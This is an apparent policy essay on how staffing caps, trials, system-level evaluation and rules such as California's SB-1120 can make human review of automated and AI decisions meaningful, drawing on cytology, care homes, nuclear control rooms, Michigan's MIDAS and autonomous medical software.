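US rules already limit cytotechnologists, who search Pap smears for abnormal cells, to 100 slides in 24 hours. They must spend at least eight hours on that many, an average of 4.8 minutes per slide, so someone who screens for only four hours may examine at most 50. Congress passed the underlying law in 1988, after newspapers reported that overworked laboratory staff were missing cancers.

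Laboratories later bought imaging software that selects the parts of a slide most likely to contain abnormal cells. In 2010 federal agencies told them to count a slide as half toward the cap if the technician looks only at those parts, and as one and a half if the technician then examines the whole slide. The cap therefore accounts for the time the software saves and the extra time a full examination takes. It may still be too high. A panel of the American Society of Cytopathology recommended in 2013 that laboratories average fewer than 70 slides per person per day.

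A cap ties deployment to staff only if the law also fixes the share of decisions that people review:

> Most decisions per day = reviewers × cap per reviewer ÷ share of decisions reviewed

If four reviewers can each check at most 100 cases a day and every decision must be reviewed, an organisation can make 400 decisions a day. If it may choose to review only 5% of decisions, it can make 8,000. A cap on its own would therefore give employers an incentive to review a smaller share of decisions.

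The unit matters too, because each has a weakness.

| What the cap counts | Where it suits | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Cases per reviewer per day | Similar cases, such as slides | Software removes the easy cases and leaves the slow ones |
| People monitored per worker | Care homes and wards | A few patients can produce most of the alerts |
| Alerts per shift | Sensors and heart monitors | The operator raises the threshold or bundles several alerts into one |
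| Minimum minutes per case | Medical or legal judgment | A reviewer leaves the file open without reading it |

Suppose a regulator caps a reviewer at 120 cases in six hours, or three minutes each. If the employer installs a filter and the remaining cases take six minutes each, the cap should fall to 60. Somebody would have to measure the time per case again whenever the filter changed.

Weighting cases by difficulty would help, but employers could set the weights too low. In a second letter, the California Nurses Association argues that hospitals' systems for scoring patients' needs cannot determine staffing by themselves, and that staffing should be based on a registered nurse's assessment. By the same reasoning, a reviewer of AI output could have the right to count a hard case as two.

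Even a crude cap would rule out the worst cases. If each of the 300,000 requests in the Cigna dispute had needed a doctor's judgment, which Cigna denies, a minimum of three minutes per request would have required about 60 doctors, each reviewing for six hours every working day for two months.

### Cutting staff only after a test

A fixed staffing ratio can keep old working methods in place after better ones exist. Japan addresses this by letting a care home reduce its staff after a trial in which the normal number of workers stay in the building and results do not get worse.

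In medicine, the MASAI trial similarly tested one radiologist with AI against two without. In 2021, the US nuclear regulator accepted simulator tests of crews by the developer NuScale in place of a traditional crew size, and approved a plan for three licensed operators to run up to twelve small reactors from one control room. TikTok, by contrast, cut its moderators without publishing a comparable test.

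A trial has to be large enough to detect the harm that matters. When a trial shows no serious harm, the sampling formula from the previous section gives the highest rate of harm that would still have a 5% chance of going unseen. For large samples, this is:

> Highest plausible rate of harm ≈ 3 ÷ number of cases without harm

A three-month trial in a home with 60 residents covers 5,400 resident-days. If no resident dies because of a missed alert, the true rate is probably below one death per 1,800 resident-days. But a rate close to that limit would still mean about 12 deaths a year in the home. The trial could detect a general decline in care, but it could not show that emergencies are handled safely.

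NuScale's method avoids this problem because a simulator can produce emergencies on demand. Other organisations could plant errors among real cases, as the study of dangerous commands in Claude Code did, to see whether a smaller team still catches them. A hospital could plant a fictitious scan. A care home can stage a fall alert at night and time the response. The Japanese rules do not require this test.

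Many AI services would be harder to test than a care home. An insurer or a benefits office has no legal staffing level, so a regulator would first have to set one. A new service has no earlier results for comparison. Software also changes faster than a bed sensor, and a supplier might replace a model before its three-month trial ended. The rule would have to specify which updates require a new test.

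Japan's trials provide little evidence about what happens near the new limit of 3.33 residents per worker. Of the nine private-sector homes in the fiscal 2024 trials, only four finished with more than three residents per worker, and the highest figure was 3.14, according to the health ministry's slides from December 2025. One home ended with slightly more staff per resident than it started with.

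Small providers gain less from testing. A home with 60 residents needs 20 full-time workers and could drop to 18. A home with 20 residents needs 6.7 and could drop to 6, which saves less than one job. The smaller home must still run a committee, a five-day time study and yearly measurements, and one worker's illness could distort its results. The ministry's slides quote an expert panel that wants support suited to a provider's size, including help with running costs and devices on loan. Several small homes could also run one trial together, though each would still need to show that its own staff can respond to emergencies in its own building.

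### Checking the system instead of each case

Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, argues that more reviewers would not solve the problem. He examined 41 policies and found that people often cannot perform the oversight the policies assign them. He also found that the policies make faulty algorithms look acceptable, because an agency can point to the person in charge and a vendor can blame that person when something goes wrong.

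Green's case rests partly on workload. Discussing Google's decisions to ban Gmail accounts, he said that overseers "are on a tight schedule" with many cases to review (Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025)). But more time would not always help. The EDPS paper describes experiments by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre in which 1,400 hiring and lending professionals were no more inclined to follow recommendations from a fair system than from a biased one. They also tended to put the company's interests ahead of fairness.

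Before an agency uses an algorithm, Green would require it to justify why an algorithm is appropriate for the decision and to show evidence that any planned human oversight will work. The public would then be able to review the justification, and a democratic body would have to approve it. Under his proposal, an algorithm could make most of the decision where little discretion is needed and the system has proved trustworthy.

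Michigan's unemployment agency used a system called MIDAS that accused people of fraud, sent questionnaires to mailboxes that many of them no longer checked, and took money from their wages and tax refunds. According to *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023), an audit found that 93% of the accusations made without human involvement were wrong, as were 44% of those a person had reviewed. The state later reversed 44,000 cases and agreed to involve a person in every finding of fraud.

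Human review apparently helped a great deal, though the two sets of cases may have differed. But a system that still wrongly accuses people in 44% of reviewed cases needs to be fixed or removed. Adding reviewers would mostly have made it look acceptable. Testing it on a few hundred old cases would have exposed the problem before anyone lost wages.

System-level checks also suit organisations short of staff. If an evaluation takes 2,000 hours, it takes that long whether it covers 10,000 decisions or ten million. The organisation with 1,000 decisions a day spends 2,000 hours on case-by-case review in 40 days. A small town that makes a few decisions a week would save nothing unless it could share an evaluation with others.

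However, an evaluation doesn't catch a mistake in one person's data, such as a mistyped income, so the person affected still needs somebody to look at her case. Evaluators are also scarce, and an agency can reduce a public justification to a formality as easily as it can human review. Green's proposal is strongest as a condition for using a system at all, alongside appeals to correct individual errors.

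### What the person in the loop is for

Crootof and colleagues object that lawmakers add a person to algorithmic decisions without working out what that person should do. They call this the "MABA-MABA trap", from the idea that men are better at some tasks and machines at others, so a mixed team must combine the strengths of both, though in practice it can combine their weaknesses. They take no general position on whether people or algorithms should decide.

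They list nine roles that a person might fill. The table adds the staffing that each would probably need.

| Role | Purpose | Staffing it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Corrective | Fix errors and bias, and allow for individual circumstances | Enough time for every case reviewed |
| Resilience | Take over or stop the system when it fails | Someone present who has kept in practice |
| Justificatory | Give reasons for a decision | Time for the cases that need an explanation |
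| Dignitary | Treat the person affected as a person | Time with that person |
| Accountability | Bear liability or blame | A named person with real control |
| Stand-in | Show that something has been done, or represent human values | Possibly very little |
| Friction | Slow decisions down | Time, deliberately |
| "Warm body" | Preserve a job | One employee, whatever the workload |
| Interface | Help people use the system | Enough staff for the questions that come in |

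A law can't set a sensible staffing level for human oversight unless it specifies the role the human is meant to play. A benefits office that wants errors corrected needs trained caseworkers with several minutes per case. If it mainly wants claimants to be heard, it could automate routine approvals and have the same caseworkers meet claimants at a counter. Crootof and colleagues treat the 2021 draft of the EU's AI Act as an example of how not to regulate. They point to railways, nuclear reactors and medical devices as fields where regulators have designed rules around people and machines together.

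The accountability role can be unfair to the person who holds it. In 2017 the US destroyer *John S. McCain* collided with another ship and ten sailors died. The crew had not realised that a new navigation system had transferred steering between stations, and the notice on the screen was tiny. The Navy charged the captain with homicide (he later pleaded guilty to dereliction of duty) and went on to buy a modified version of the system for other destroyers. A reviewer with eight seconds per case is in a similar position every day, and *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) warns that the law can make scapegoats of reviewers for failures outside their control.

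### Where the machine does better alone

Some people would go further and remove the reviewer. They argue that if she makes the results worse, a short-staffed employer is wasting her time and harming the people she is supposed to protect.

The best-known evidence for this is a 2024 study by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, which pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people and AI together did 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone. The losses came in decision tasks, while tasks that involved creating content showed significantly greater gains. Adding a person helped where people were already better than the AI and hurt where the AI was better. As software improves, AI becomes better than people at more tasks.

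These experiments predate today's models, and they don't settle whether people should oversee AI. People working with AI still did much better than people working alone. The pooled results measure average performance, so they show little about a reviewer whose job is to stop one disastrous decision in 10,000.

Similarly, in the newer Claude Code study described earlier, adding human approval to the software's check hardly helped. But it may matter whether the human or the software does the work first. In a 2025 study that OpenAI ran with Penda Health, a group of clinics in Nairobi, clinicians saw patients and software warned them about possible mistakes. Over almost 40,000 visits, clinicians with the software made 16% fewer diagnostic errors than those without it. This arrangement needs no extra reviewers, but clinicians still have to see the patients.

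Regulators have already authorised medical software to act without a doctor's review:

- In 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration authorised IDx-DR, which examines photographs of the eye for damage from diabetes and determines whether to refer the patient to a specialist. In its trial of 900 people it detected about 87% of cases and correctly cleared about 90% of people without the disease.
- In 2022 Oxipit's ChestLink received European certification to report chest X-rays that show no abnormality. It passes the others to a radiologist.
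- In 2025 NICE, which evaluates treatments for England's health service, conditionally recommended DERM for three years while hospitals gather more evidence. DERM assesses suspected skin cancers and can clear some patients without a dermatologist.
- In January 2026 Utah began a pilot in which the company Doctronic's software renews prescriptions for about 190 common drugs. Doctors review the first 250 renewals in each class of drug.

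These tasks are narrow, and most of the systems pass doubtful or serious cases to a doctor. Utah's threshold also shows that a short test can prove little. If the doctors found no error in 250 renewals, the true error rate could still be as high as 1.2%, or 1,200 wrong renewals in every 100,000.

A company can accept responsibility for its autonomous system's mistakes, as the maker of IDx-DR has said it does for its software's diagnoses. An insured company may be a better defendant for the patient than an exhausted reviewer. Appeals are harder to arrange, because a patient whose eye disease the software misses has no reason to complain, unlike someone whose prescription it refuses.

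Even if software makes fewer errors than people on average, a rare failure can cancel that benefit, because a faulty update affects every case at once. Suppose a clinic has 100,000 cases a year, and people would get 5% of them wrong while the software gets 2% wrong. The software then prevents 3,000 errors a year. If an update raises its error rate to 50%, it makes about 920 extra errors a week, which cancels the year's benefit in a little over three weeks. Staff who check a small sample every day would notice such a failure almost immediately, but they would take much longer to notice one that affected only a small group of patients.

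When the software fails, somebody also has to do the work by hand. If the clinic has gone five years without employing anyone to read images, it may have to close until the supplier fixes the software.

### Decisions that only a person may make

By contrast, California's Physicians Make Decisions Act bars health insurers from letting software deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed doctor or other competent clinician may decide that treatment isn't medically necessary, after considering the treating provider's recommendation, the patient's history and the individual circumstances (California Legislature, *SB-1120 Health care coverage*, 2024). The California Medical Association, which represents about 50,000 doctors, sponsored the bill, according to the California State Senate.

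Earlier law already provided for licensed clinicians to make these decisions, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly. The Act requires the clinician to consider the patient's own information, which makes it harder to satisfy that rule with a signature alone. When an insurer turns down a request, it must also give the treating doctor the name and direct telephone number of the professional responsible, so a clinician who signs hundreds of denials a day could receive many calls.

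The Act sets maximum review times but no minimum. Insurers have five business days for an ordinary request, 72 hours for an urgent one and 30 days for a review after treatment. These limits protect patients from delay, but they also push an insurer with too few doctors to review each case faster. The California Department of Insurance's *Use of Artificial Intelligence, Algorithms and Other Software Tools in Utilization Management* (2025) adds neither a minimum time nor a caseload limit. But it confirms that the department can inspect the tools, so an auditor could at least ask for the time spent on each denial.

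Other rules could copy the Act's approach of restricting denials while leaving insurers free to automate approvals. Insurers then need clinicians only for the requests they might refuse, and an insurer short of doctors can meet the deadlines by approving more requests. The shortage costs the insurer money, whereas a hospital that can't meet its nurse ratio turns patients away. The objection is that insurers would pass on the cost of unnecessary treatment in higher premiums.

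*States Expand Guardrails on AI Use in Health Insurance Decisions* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports that other states are also regulating AI in coverage decisions. A bill in Congress, the Doctors Not AI Act, would require a licensed professional to decide every denial that involves medical judgment and would forbid that professional to presume that the AI is right. Skeete's summary of the bill's main duties in *Doctors Not AI Act of 2026* does not include a minimum review time.

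Patients can still face burdens when humans make the decisions on denials. Medicare, the US health insurance programme for older people, is testing AI in the advance approval of several services. Officials say that advance approval can reduce fraud and costs, but doctors and patients complain of errors, delays and red tape (Tahir (2026), in *Medicare’s AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays*). A patient who waits weeks for approval goes without care in the meantime, even without a denial by software.

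### When no reviewer is available

Each of these rules can lead to a choice between running a system with too little review and not running it. The better option depends on what happens to people while the system is off.

Suppose 1,000 people with diabetes are due for an eye examination, 100 of them have disease that needs treatment, and the local specialists have time for 400 examinations. If the specialists examine 400 people at random and make no mistakes, they find 40 cases. Software as accurate as IDx-DR was in its trial would screen all 1,000, detect 87 cases and raise 90 false alarms. The specialists could examine all 177 people it referred and use their remaining 223 appointments to check some of those it had cleared, which would find three or four more cases. A rule that a specialist must do every examination would leave about 50 more people with undetected disease.

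The comparison comes out differently when the system takes something away from people.

| System | If it runs with weak review | If it waits for a reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Eye screening | Some disease goes unnoticed | More goes unnoticed, because nobody examines those people |
| Insurance denials | Patients lose care they need | The insurer pays for some unnecessary care |
| Fraud detection in benefits | Innocent people lose wages and refunds | The state recovers some money late or not at all |
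| Bed sensors at night | Staff may reach a resident too late | Staff go back to regular rounds, if there are enough of them |

An insurer or a state can usually bear a delay better than a patient or a claimant can bear a wrong decision. Regulators therefore have good reason to require adequate review before a system may deny, accuse or charge anyone, even if that slows deployment. They could accept less review for a service that people would otherwise go without, if tests show that the software is accurate and staff keep checking samples of its results.

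Employers would have an incentive to exaggerate their shortages under such a rule. TikTok, for example, chose to have fewer Danish-speaking moderators. California already has a suitable test for hospitals, which must show that they have exhausted their on-call list to avoid a fine. A similar test could require an operator that wants to run with fewer reviewers to show what pay and hours it offered and how many qualified people declined.
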